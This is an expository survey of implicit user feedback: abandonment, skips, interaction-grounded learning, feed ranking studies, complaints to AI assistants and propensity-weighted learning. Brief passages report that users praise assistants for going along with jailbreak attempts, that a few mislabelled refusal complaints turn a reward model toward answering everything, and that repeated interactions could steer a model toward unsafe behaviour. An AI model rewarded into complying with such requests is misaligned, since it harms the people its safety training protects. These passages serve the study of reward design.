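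Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, describe how search abandonment was at first a sign of dissatisfaction but became ambiguous once results pages started to include answers. A designer who had tested the signal before that change would have needed to test it again.

Other behaviour can help to separate good abandonment from bad. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) used touch gestures on the results page to identify good abandonment with 75% accuracy, higher than with the query and the rest of the session alone. That is useful for measuring a search engine as a whole, but with a quarter of the labels wrong, it is a weak basis for judging a single search.

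### Accepted and reverted edits

A programmer who accepts an edit from a coding assistant usually thinks it is worth keeping for now, but may still plan to rewrite half of it or may only want to see whether it runs. Undoing an edit usually means that it was wrong, but programmers also undo good edits when their plans change or when they discard a whole batch because of one mistake.

An edit that is still in the code a day later is stronger evidence of approval, because the programmer has had time to run it. Cursor used a measure of this kind in the live test of its coding agent. But code can also survive because nobody has looked at it, and the faults that take longest to find are often the most serious. A sensible test of this measure would take a random sample of kept and reverted edits, ask the programmers what they thought of each one, and check whether the code worked. The two checks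 could disagree, since a working edit may not be what the programmer wanted.

### Return visits

People who come back usually found their last visit useful, but they may also return out of habit, in response to a notification, or because they are still trying to solve the same problem. If someone opens a support assistant three times in one day, it may have failed to help them each time.

A user's return also reflects a whole visit, and more often a whole history of visits, so it is hard to tell which of the many videos they watched led to it. In Meta's survey research, people's answers about whether a video was worth their time did not significantly improve predictions of who would return, so a return is poor evidence that a particular item was worthwhile.

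### Learning what each person's signals mean

Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer from the data what each person's signals mean, whereas scoring every click as +1 assumes that clicks mean the same thing for everyone. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) defined the original setting, in which the system observes a situation, takes an action and receives some feedback, but never observes the reward. Maghakian and colleagues adapted the method to recommenders, with three possible rewards: 1 if the person is satisfied, 0 if they are indifferent and −1 if they are dissatisfied.

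The method relies on the fact that if someone's reaction depends on how they feel about an item, the reaction also helps to identify the item. Suppose a news app shows a reader one of ten articles at random, each with a 10% chance of appearing. If the reader clicks on everything, a click leaves those chances unchanged and isn't evidence of how they feel. If they linger mainly on the third article, learning that they lingered might raise the chance that they saw that article from 10% to 40%, so lingering must reflect some feeling about it. For another reader, clicking could be the informative signal.

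In practice the method has four steps.

1. Show items at random, or reweight existing logs to imitate random choice.
2. Train a model to guess which item the person saw from who they are and how they reacted.
3. If the reaction makes the item more than twice as likely as it was before, conclude that the person was not indifferent. Otherwise set the reward to 0.
4. Use a reaction that is certainly negative, such as a press of the dislike button, to separate dissatisfaction from satisfaction.

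The factor of two comes from an assumption that people are indifferent to random items more than half the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(item | indifferent) = P(indifferent | item) × P(item) ÷ P(indifferent)

The first term on the right is at most 1 and the last is more than ½, so indifference cannot make an item more than twice as likely.

The fourth step must account for dissatisfied people who don't press dislike. If a fifth of dissatisfied reactions are dislikes, each dislike scores −5 and every other strong reaction scores +1, so a dissatisfied person's skip wrongly scores +1. But an item that always dissatisfies this person averages 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, which is below the 0 for indifference, so the recommender learns to avoid it. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues simulated people who skipped 80% of the time when dissatisfied,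 and the recommender learned what they disliked.

Without some assumption linking reactions to rewards, no method could recover one from the other. This version makes four:

- A person shows the same feeling in the same way, whatever the item.
- People are indifferent to most items chosen at random.
- Each of a person's reactions has only one meaning.
- Satisfied people never give the certainly negative reaction, and a fixed share of dissatisfied reactions take that form.

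The third assumption is a serious obstacle to learning from skips. It held in the simulation, where skipping always meant dissatisfaction, but it fails for a listener who skips one song because they dislike it and another because they have played it all week. The method can learn that two people use skips differently, but not that one person skips for different reasons. A designer could partly address this by logging skips that follow many recent plays of the song as a separate reaction.

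Maghakian and colleagues tried the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with a system trained on clicks alone, it reduced dislikes by about 8% and slightly increased clicks and likes. It did about as well as the existing reward, which engineers had built by hand. A version with only two rewards, which could not distinguish dissatisfaction from satisfaction, increased dislikes by about 34% because it optimised for strong reactions of either kind.

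Later work has proved stronger mathematical guarantees for the method, though they hold only when their assumptions are met. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives algorithms whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as interactions accumulate, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends this to interactions with several turns.

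### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

All the signals so far are used to try to estimate what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this worked in a feed that relied on such signals. Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes.

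In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person these tweets in random order and asked questions about each one, including whether the person wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

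| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranking had made people spend more time on the service. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms choose rankings that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

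The researchers then picked the ten tweets each person said they most wanted from the twenty or so collected. This feed was less angry and partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer that were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore reduce their exposure to opposing views.

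The comparison covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. People may also be more reflective when judging twenty tweets in a survey than when scrolling through a feed. Still, using a large amount of data on behaviour improved surprisingly little on the simple alternative of showing the newest tweets from followed accounts.

Different kinds of engagement may deserve different treatment. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15).

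Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies barely matched them for Republicans and had a slightly negative correlation with them for Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of engagement, but X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post therefore leads X to show people more posts like it. They haven't tested that explanation experimentally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

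### Whether to trust what people do or what they say

Economists have usually trusted what people choose (revealed preference) more than what they say they want (stated preference). Watching something takes time, whereas a survey answer commits people to nothing, and they may give the answer that makes them look good. Behaviour also comes from the real setting in which people use a service. User demand can also be mistaken for manipulation by an algorithm. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

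Critics reply that much of the behaviour services record is impulsive. Someone may linger on an insult because it is hard to ignore, then wish they had never seen it. Choices also depend on the interface, because people click on whatever is at the top and watch whatever plays next. On this view, a system that learns from behaviour partly learns the effects of its own design.

Both sides can accept most of this evidence, but they disagree about how to interpret someone who keeps watching videos they say they don't want. One side treats the watching as the person's real preference and the survey answer as an aspiration, while the other treats the answer as their considered judgment and the watching as a lapse. More viewing data can't settle this. Asking people later whether they are glad they watched would help, though memory and embarrassment can affect their answers.

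The evidence on position and trust rules out treating raw behaviour as preference, since moving an item changes how often people click it even though the item is the same. This doesn't mean survey answers are right whenever they conflict with behaviour, and the narrower political feed is a reason for caution. The most defensible approach is to use behaviour to predict people's considered judgments, as Meta did with its survey for Reels, and to investigate large disagreements before deciding which to believe.

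### Testing a skip against survey answers

A designer can measure how well a skip indicates dissatisfaction by comparing it with answers to a random survey. Precision is here the share of skips that came from dissatisfied people, and recall the share of dissatisfied people who skipped. Suppose that a video service collects 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are "dissatisfied", and tries three definitions of a skip (the numbers are invented):

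| Definition of a skip | Skips | From dissatisfied people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left before the end | 6,000 | 1,700 | 28% | 85% |
| Left within 3 seconds | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40% | 50% |
| Left within 3 seconds, and rarely skips | 500 | 300 | 60% | 15% |

Picking views at random would give a precision of 20%, so the first definition is only a little better than guessing. The second doubles that rate, though most of its skips still came from people who weren't dissatisfied. The third is the most reliable, but it misses most dissatisfaction.

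1. Fix the definitions before looking at the answers. Otherwise the designer may pick whichever one fits this sample by luck.
2. Survey skipped videos as well as watched ones, with no minimum viewing time.
3. Calculate precision and recall for each definition, and compare the precision with the overall rate of dissatisfaction.
4. Repeat the calculation for short and long videos, for frequent and infrequent skippers, and for different times of day.
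5. Ask some of the people who skipped why they did so, with options such as "I don't like it", "I've seen enough of these lately", "I already know it" and "not in the mood".
6. Set the penalty from the results. With the second definition, 40% of skips came from dissatisfied people, compared with 13% of the other views (1,000 of 7,500). Penalties of 0.40 and 0.13 would reflect that evidence better than 1 and 0.
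7. Check the chosen definition on the answers held back, and test it again whenever the interface or the recommender changes. If a new version starts videos with a slow title screen, for example, more people may skip within three seconds without liking the videos any less.

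## Finding negative feedback in conversations with AI assistants

People who are unhappy with an AI assistant often give the reason in their next message ("no, the other file", "shorter, please"), usually without clicking the thumbs-down button. A video recommender, by contrast, has to infer why someone skipped a video. Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-ups when it tests its coding agent. These messages take more work to use than clicks because a person or a model has to read each one and decide whether it is a complaint, a change of mind or the next question.

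### Four kinds of complaint

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative feedback into four types, which they take from earlier work by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Suppose that someone has asked for five packed lunches for a child who can't eat nuts (the replies are invented):

| Type | The person's next message | What a designer can infer |
|---|---|---|
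| Rephrasing | "I mean lunches she can eat cold at school." | The answer missed the request, or the request was unclear |
| Saying it is wrong | "These aren't right." | Something is wrong, but not what |
| Saying how to fix it | "Thursday's has almonds. Use sunflower seeds." | The mistake and the remedy |
| Asking for what was missing | "How much of each thing do I buy?" | The answer was incomplete, or the person has moved on to the shopping |

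Researchers disagree about the fourth type. Liu and colleagues define it as asking for information that the answer left out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) defines it as expressing doubt, as in "Are you sure?" A "negative" label can therefore cover anything from a dangerous mistake to a reasonable follow-up question.

### Labelling messages automatically

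Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label these messages in bulk. They gave it whole conversations, along with definitions and examples of each type, and had it label every user message after the first. They then compared its labels with their own for 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly test and compare models, and 34 came from WildChat, where people use a free chatbot for everyday tasks.

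Even people don't fully agree on these labels. Two researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message was positive, negative or neither was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the exact type of feedback was 0.60.

The model did much worse. It found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. When it also had to separate complaints from praise, it found 58.2% of the complaints, but only 29.9% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. At those rates, if 250 of 1,000 messages contain a complaint, the model finds about 146 of them and wrongly flags about 341 others. Training on such labels would penalise acceptable answers more often than bad ones.

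GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and larger ones seem to do better. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. They checked 200 by hand and found that most of the model's positive and negative labels were correct.

Larger models also misread polite feedback. In *Learning through Discernment*, a 32-billion-parameter model labelled reactions it had written itself, and it mistook about half of the politely unhappy ones and about half of the sarcastic ones for approval. An early version of the study's feedback reader also took "thank you so much for trying" as a sign of success. Three of the five small shopping agents that learned from this reader were trained on such mistakes on the first night, and soon bought almost nothing.

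Even when feedback is read correctly, it can mislead if the user doesn't know what happened. The same study tested customer-service agents with simulated customers who couldn't see whether a booking or refund had gone through. The customers sincerely thanked the agents, and the reader correctly recognised their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as good examples were failures. The percentage may differ for real customers, but they can't report a failed refund before they find out about it either, so designers need to check such outcomes directly.

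### Complaints about refusals and praise for compliance

Users can also be right about what happened and still reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests people made before praising an assistant were slightly more toxic than average. Reading the conversations, they saw people praising the assistant for going along with inappropriate requests. Some were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safety training) and used praise to encourage it. Training on every answer that drew praise would also reinforce the answers that went along with these requests.

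The opposite problem is a complaint about a correct refusal. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled, and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. But even a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 responses, labelled by how the user reacted. In a second check, they found about 572 complaints about justified refusals, roughly 0.3% of the data, and corrected those labels.

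Without this check, the reward model's accuracy on sensitive requests, where it should prefer a refusal, fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had learned to favour answering, whatever the request.

### How often people complain

Liu and colleagues report that feedback becomes more common as conversations go on, and that little of it is positive. By their count, 73 of 108 second messages contained feedback, as did 109 of 111 messages from the fifth onwards. These figures need caution because the paper's results are inconsistent. Its tests of the detector on the same conversations imply that 67% of messages contained feedback in one case and only about 25% in another.

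Other estimates vary just as widely. Peng and colleagues' classifier labelled 17% of follow-ups in WildChat negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) estimates that 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat are renewed attempts that include feedback. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to chat with 20 models, including some of the best available in early 2026, and found that only 2.9% of user messages retried or revised an earlier request.

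People may have less to complain about with newer models, but part of the gap comes from differences in definitions. Jin and colleagues classed 57% of messages as extending or building on the previous task, and another researcher might count some of those as requests for missing information. A company that tracks its complaint rate should therefore keep the definitions and the labelling model fixed. Otherwise the rate may change even if users are just as satisfied as before.

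### Training on complaints: mixed results

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints could help improve a model. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained weaker models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. The table gives the scores of one model, Vicuna-7B, trained with data from WildChat. The two tests use different scales, and higher is better on both.

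| Training data | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The researchers tried two models and two sources of conversations. Using the content of the complaint improved the score on short questions in three of the four combinations and lowered it on long questions in all four.

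They suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the person wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows the instructions less closely. That is plausible given how the training works. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The model is trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request, which didn't mention that requirement, so it may learn to add requirements that nobody stated.

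### The case that complaints work and the judges are wrong

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is a strong signal, and that researchers have underrated it because the AI models they use as judges often can't recognise the improvement it brings. To test this on answers with known mistakes, they took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had a model make four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of small error. For example, the model might delete the condition from a database command so that the command erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. They paired each of the 2,000 flawed answers with a simulated complaint explaining how to fix it, and also extracted 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations.

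Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer with and without the complaint. The table shows how often a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged that the revision had fixed the problem.

| Answers and model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberate errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
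| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text gives different figures for the smaller model on deliberate errors (42.7% and 77.9%), but its breakdown by type of error averages to the figures in the table. The complaint helped considerably under either set of figures.

Next, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. They looked at cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that revision. When the larger model wrote the revisions, the judge chose it 54.6% of the time on deliberate errors and 34% on real conversations. When the smaller model wrote them, the rates were 81% and 54%.

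One reason is that a model struggles to judge repairs to errors it couldn't have fixed without the complaint. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% when it needed the complaint. Another reason is that revisions written without a complaint changed tone and layout more, which seemed to make the judge favor them even when the mistake was still there.

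The results on deliberate errors are convincing. People who checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, not far above chance, which makes the repair rates and the 34% there doubtful. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices scored against an incorrect verdict. The test on real conversations also counts an answer as fixed if it does what the complaint asked, even when the complaint was mistaken. This favours the revision whose author had seen the complaint.

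The study also doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on the revisions. In Liu and colleagues' training experiment, GPT-4 graded answers to both short and long questions under the same instructions. A general bias against feedback would have lowered the scores on both, but on short questions the models trained on answers revised using complaints usually did better. Complaints clearly help a model revise the answer a user complained about, but it is less certain that training on the revisions improves its answers to other users.

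### Complaints that apply to everyone and personal wishes

Some complaints identify a problem for everyone, such as a recipe with no cooking time, while others identify a problem only for some people, such as a recipe with meat. To separate the two, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each real complaint contained something that should change the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% this way. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the rest.

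So about half of the complaints would be poor training data for a model that serves everyone. Liu and colleagues did not separate general complaints from personal ones, which may have contributed to the losses on long questions. A designer could train the shared model on the general complaints and save each personal one as a preference for the user who made it.

It is not always clear from a single message whether a user is stating a preference or pointing out a flaw in the answer. One person who writes "make it shorter" is stating a preference, but if a third of users write it after the same kind of question, the usual answer is probably too long.

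### Why the words matter more than the sign

Suppose a 300-word answer contains one wrong date and the person points it out. If a designer turns this complaint into a reward of −1, training makes the whole answer less likely, including the 299 words that were fine, and gives the model no information about the right date. With many examples, the model might learn which parts of its answers people object to, but the person had already identified the mistake in a single complaint.

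Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much detail helps by varying what the simulated complaints contained. Without a complaint, the smaller model fixed 49% of the deliberate errors. It fixed 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Being told only that the answer was wrong therefore gave about a third of the improvement that came from the full correction.

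### Methods that train on the next message

Recent methods differ in how much of the user's message they keep. Peng and colleagues reduce each reaction to a score from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction) and drop the messages that remain unclear. Their reward model estimates the probabilities that a response deserves a score above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.4.

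On one standard test of reward models, the larger version did worse than seven of eight conventional models trained on preferences between pairs of answers. It beat all eight on another test, designed so that a model can't pick the right answer by its style or length. The same amount of data produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many people, which is an advantage of using feedback from the public. *DRIFT* (2025) also bases preference training on the dissatisfaction that users express.

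*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that keeps more of the content. A model rewrites the original answer to do what the person's next message asked for, and the researchers then train the assistant to prefer the rewrite. They discard any rewrite that scores below the original on a reward based on the user's preferences. This guards against follow-ups that would make the answer worse, though it relies on the reward being accurate.

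Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message without labelling it or rewriting the answer. The model reads its own answer twice, once as it originally wrote it and once with the person's next message added to the prompt. Each word of the answer then gets a score (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word):

score = log(probability of the word given the next message ÷ probability without it)

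Suppose an assistant drafts an email beginning "Hey" and the person asks for something more formal. With that request in its context, the model might give "Hey" a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.30, for a score of log(0.1), or about −2.3. The word "Friday" later in the email might have a probability of 0.60 with or without the request, for a score of 0 (the numbers are invented). Training then makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails and leaves "Friday" alone. If the person's next message is instead about something unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, nearly all the scores are close to zero, so training changes the model little.

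The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, it rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. These modest improvements required no annotators or separate reward model.

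The same method can adapt a model to one person. After a model had 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. But the method can't distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to weaken the model's safety training, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could use repeated interactions to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

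### Why people rarely give detailed feedback

These methods work best when people explain what is wrong, which takes effort. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant goes wrong. Many of them just repeated the request, started a new chat or fixed the answer themselves. The researchers identified four barriers:

- The assistant loses track of the goal, so people get tired of explaining it again.
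- People can't easily check whether the answer is true or whether their correction worked.
- They know that something is wrong but can't find the words for it.
- They write as little as possible, such as "try again", and the assistant has too little to go on.

Some of the less experienced users had not realised that they could correct the assistant. For the others, giving up was often sensible, since rewriting a paragraph can take less time than explaining what is wrong with it.

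The researchers then built an interface called FeedbackGPT, in which people could attach comments to parts of an answer, undo a change, compare versions and get help turning a vague complaint into a specific one. Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT for writing tasks. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. Messages did not become significantly clearer, and people didn't rate the finished text or their own productivity significantly higher.

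Some participants found the new interface more demanding, and nine of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. Participants had also agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so they may have been more patient than someone who wants a quick answer. The study shows that a better interface can get more detailed feedback from users, but it didn't test whether that detail produces a better model.

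Even people who keep talking to an assistant may not mention what bothered them. Jin and colleagues asked participants to record their reactions during the conversation, where the assistant couldn't see them. One participant, who was preparing for a trip to a conference, got a standard checklist and thought it was generic and didn't account for the conference. Their next message just asked for a structured breakdown, which looks like an ordinary request.

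## Learning when most people give no feedback

Users may say nothing about an assistant's checklist whether they find it perfect or too generic, so most outputs in a log are unlabelled. Dropping all of these outputs discards most of the evidence, while counting them all as failures may teach the model to avoid good answers. Any other approach needs an assumption about who stays silent and why.

### Why counting silence as disapproval fails

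In the earlier example, people often copy the assistant's factual answers but rarely its conversational replies. The assistant gives 1,000 replies of each kind, and 700 of each satisfy the user.

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of satisfied people who copy (propensity) | 60% | 5% |
| Copies in the log | 420 | 35 |
| Apparent satisfaction if silence means disapproval | 42% | 3.5% |
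| Copies ÷ propensity | 700 | 700 |
| Sampling error of that estimate | about 26 | about 116 |
| Estimate if the designer's propensity is one point too low | 712 | 875 |

Dividing by the propensity removes the false gap between the two kinds of reply, but the corrected figure for conversation is imprecise. The number of copied conversational replies typically varies by only about 6 from one batch of 1,000 replies to the next, but dividing by 5% multiplies this sampling error by 20, to about 120.

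A small mistake in the propensity also matters far more when the propensity is low. If the true propensity is 5% and a designer assumes 4%, they overestimate satisfaction with conversation by a quarter. Collecting more replies reduces the sampling error but not this mistake.

### Silence as a weak negative

The simplest remedy is to keep silence as a negative but give it little weight. Hu and colleagues did this for television. For each household and programme they set a preference *p*, which is 1 if the household watched any of the programme and 0 if it didn't, and a confidence

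*c* = 1 + α*r*

where *r* is the number of times the household watched the programme in full. With α = 40, which worked well for them, one full viewing has a confidence of 41 and an unwatched programme has a confidence of 1. The model then chooses its predictions to minimise

sum over all pairs of *c* × (*p* − prediction)²

plus a penalty that keeps it from fitting the training data too closely. The sum includes unwatched programmes because most of the negative evidence lies there. If the model saw only watched programmes, it could predict 1 for everything.

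Hu and colleagues tested the method on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes, using a version of *c* that rises with the logarithm of *r*. They ranked some 17,000 programmes for each household and checked what it watched in the following week, leaving out programmes it had already seen. On average, the programmes households watched were 8.35% of the way down the list, compared with 16.46% for a list ordered by popularity and 50% for a random one. Using confidence levels improved the average from 10.49% to 8.56% for models of the same size. These figures measure how well the model predicts viewing, which may differ from enjoyment.

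The method gives every unwatched programme the same confidence. Hu and colleagues call this a computational convenience, since households may miss programmes for different reasons, such as not knowing about them or watching a favourite that is on at the same time.

A single weight can't correct the estimates in the copying example either. Suppose a copied reply counts *w* times as much as an uncopied one. If *w* is about 3.2, the estimated satisfaction rate is correct for factual answers, at 70%, but only 10% for conversation. If *w* is about 64, the estimate is correct for conversation but rises to 98% for factual answers. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, prove more generally that using one weight for all positives leaves the training objective biased whenever propensities differ.

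Another approach is to give silence more weight when the person probably saw the item, since not choosing a film that has appeared ten times is better evidence of a lack of interest than not choosing one that never appeared. Saito and colleagues show that this approach is also biased, because it concentrates training on items that people see often, so the model learns little about items they rarely see.

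### Ranking observed items above unobserved ones

A recommender often needs to know only how to order items, not how many people each one satisfies. In *BPR* (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out a flaw in training a model to predict 1 for purchases and 0 for everything else. The items marked 0 are the ones the model will later have to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit that data perfectly would give them all the same score.

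Their method instead trains on pairs, each with an item *i* that the person bought and an item *j* that they didn't. It assumes only that the person prefers *i* to *j*, with

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = σ(score of *i* − score of *j*)

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training raises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over randomly drawn pairs, again with a penalty against overfitting. Two items that the person never bought form no pair, so the model remains free to rank one above the other.

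Rendle and colleagues tested this on purchases from an online shop and on Netflix ratings with the stars removed. They hid one action per person and measured how often the model ranked the hidden item above items the person hadn't chosen. On the Netflix data, their model with 8 numbers for each person and film did about as well as one trained by the weighted method with 128. As in the television study, the test measured how well the model predicted the next action. On Netflix, the model learned which films people would rate, including those they would rate badly.

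Training on pairs of replies doesn't remove the bias if the two replies in a pair differ in how likely people are to give feedback on them. In the copying example, 92% of copied replies are factual, while 62% of uncopied ones are conversational, so a model trained on random pairs of copied and uncopied replies would learn to prefer factual answers in general. Pairing replies of the same kind avoids this. But 69% of the uncopied conversational replies satisfied the user, so most conversational pairs would compare two good replies. If satisfied users are equally likely to copy any conversational reply, those pairs add noise without changing the ranking on average.

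### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning methods work with data in which some cases are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, give the medical example of a phone app for reporting migraines, where a day without a report may mean either that the patient had no migraine or that they didn't use the app.

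The classic version assumes that every positive case has the same chance *c* of getting a label. Researchers call such labels "selected completely at random". For copying, this gives

probability of satisfaction = probability of a copy ÷ *c*

Researchers can't estimate *c* from the log alone. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) list the assumptions they add in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. One is that every case in some recognisable group is positive. For example, if every unit conversion satisfied the user and users copied 60% of them, *c* would be 60%.

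A constant *c* fails in the copying example. Across both kinds of reply, satisfied people copy 455 times out of 1,400, or 32.5%. Dividing each kind's copy rate by 32.5% gives a satisfaction rate of 129% for factual answers, which is impossible, and 11% for conversation. In tests by Bekker and colleagues, methods that assumed a constant propensity sometimes did worse than treating every unlabelled case as negative. These methods are designed to label the right number of cases as positive, but when they label the wrong cases, they miss real positives and add false ones.

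A designer can check the assumption with outside data. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that if every positive case is equally likely to be labelled, the labelled cases have the same mix of features as all positive cases. Here, 92% of copied replies are factual, compared with half of the replies that satisfied people. The designer could find this mismatch with a random survey of satisfaction, but not from the copies alone.

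### Inverse-propensity weighting

A weaker assumption is that the propensity varies only with things the designer can observe, such as the kind of request. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Copying is an example, because dissatisfied people never copy. Bekker and colleagues point out that this is true of all positive-only feedback, even when satisfied people give feedback at a constant rate.

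If *e* is the propensity, each copy stands for 1/*e* satisfied people, of whom 1/*e* − 1 didn't copy. Let *L*₁ be the penalty that the model's prediction incurs if the person was satisfied, and *L*₀ the penalty if they were not. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then

copied reply: (1/*e*) × *L*₁ + (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*₀

uncopied reply: *L*₀

With a propensity of 5%, each copied conversational reply counts as 20 satisfied people and minus 19 dissatisfied ones. The 35 copies therefore give 35 × 20 = 700 satisfied people, which is the correct total. The 965 uncopied replies each count as one dissatisfied person, and the copies subtract 35 × 19 = 665, which leaves the correct total of 300.

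Saito and colleagues prove that with correct propensities this loss equals, on average, the loss from knowing everyone's true preference. They also derive its variance. For a single reply that satisfies with probability *q*, the variance is proportional to

*q* × (1/*e* − *q*)

which is 0.68 for a factual answer and 13.5 for a conversational reply. Multiplying by 1,000 and taking the square root gives the sampling errors of 26 and 116 in the table.

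Designers limit that error by setting a floor on the propensity. A floor of 10% would halve the error for conversation to about 58, but it would also halve the estimate to 350. Designers accept this known bias because the floor makes training steadier.

Saito and colleagues used ratings from a Yahoo music service, training on songs that people had chosen to rate and testing on songs picked at random. Their method improved three measures of the top five recommendations by 9.6% to 26.6% over the method that weights items by exposure. For rare songs, however, the exposure method was better at choosing the top recommendation. The researchers suggest that their propensities may be the cause. They divided each song's clicks by those of the most popular song and took the square root of the result, so a song with a quarter as many clicks got a propensity of 50%. This treats popularity as a result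 of exposure, although some songs get more clicks because people like them more.

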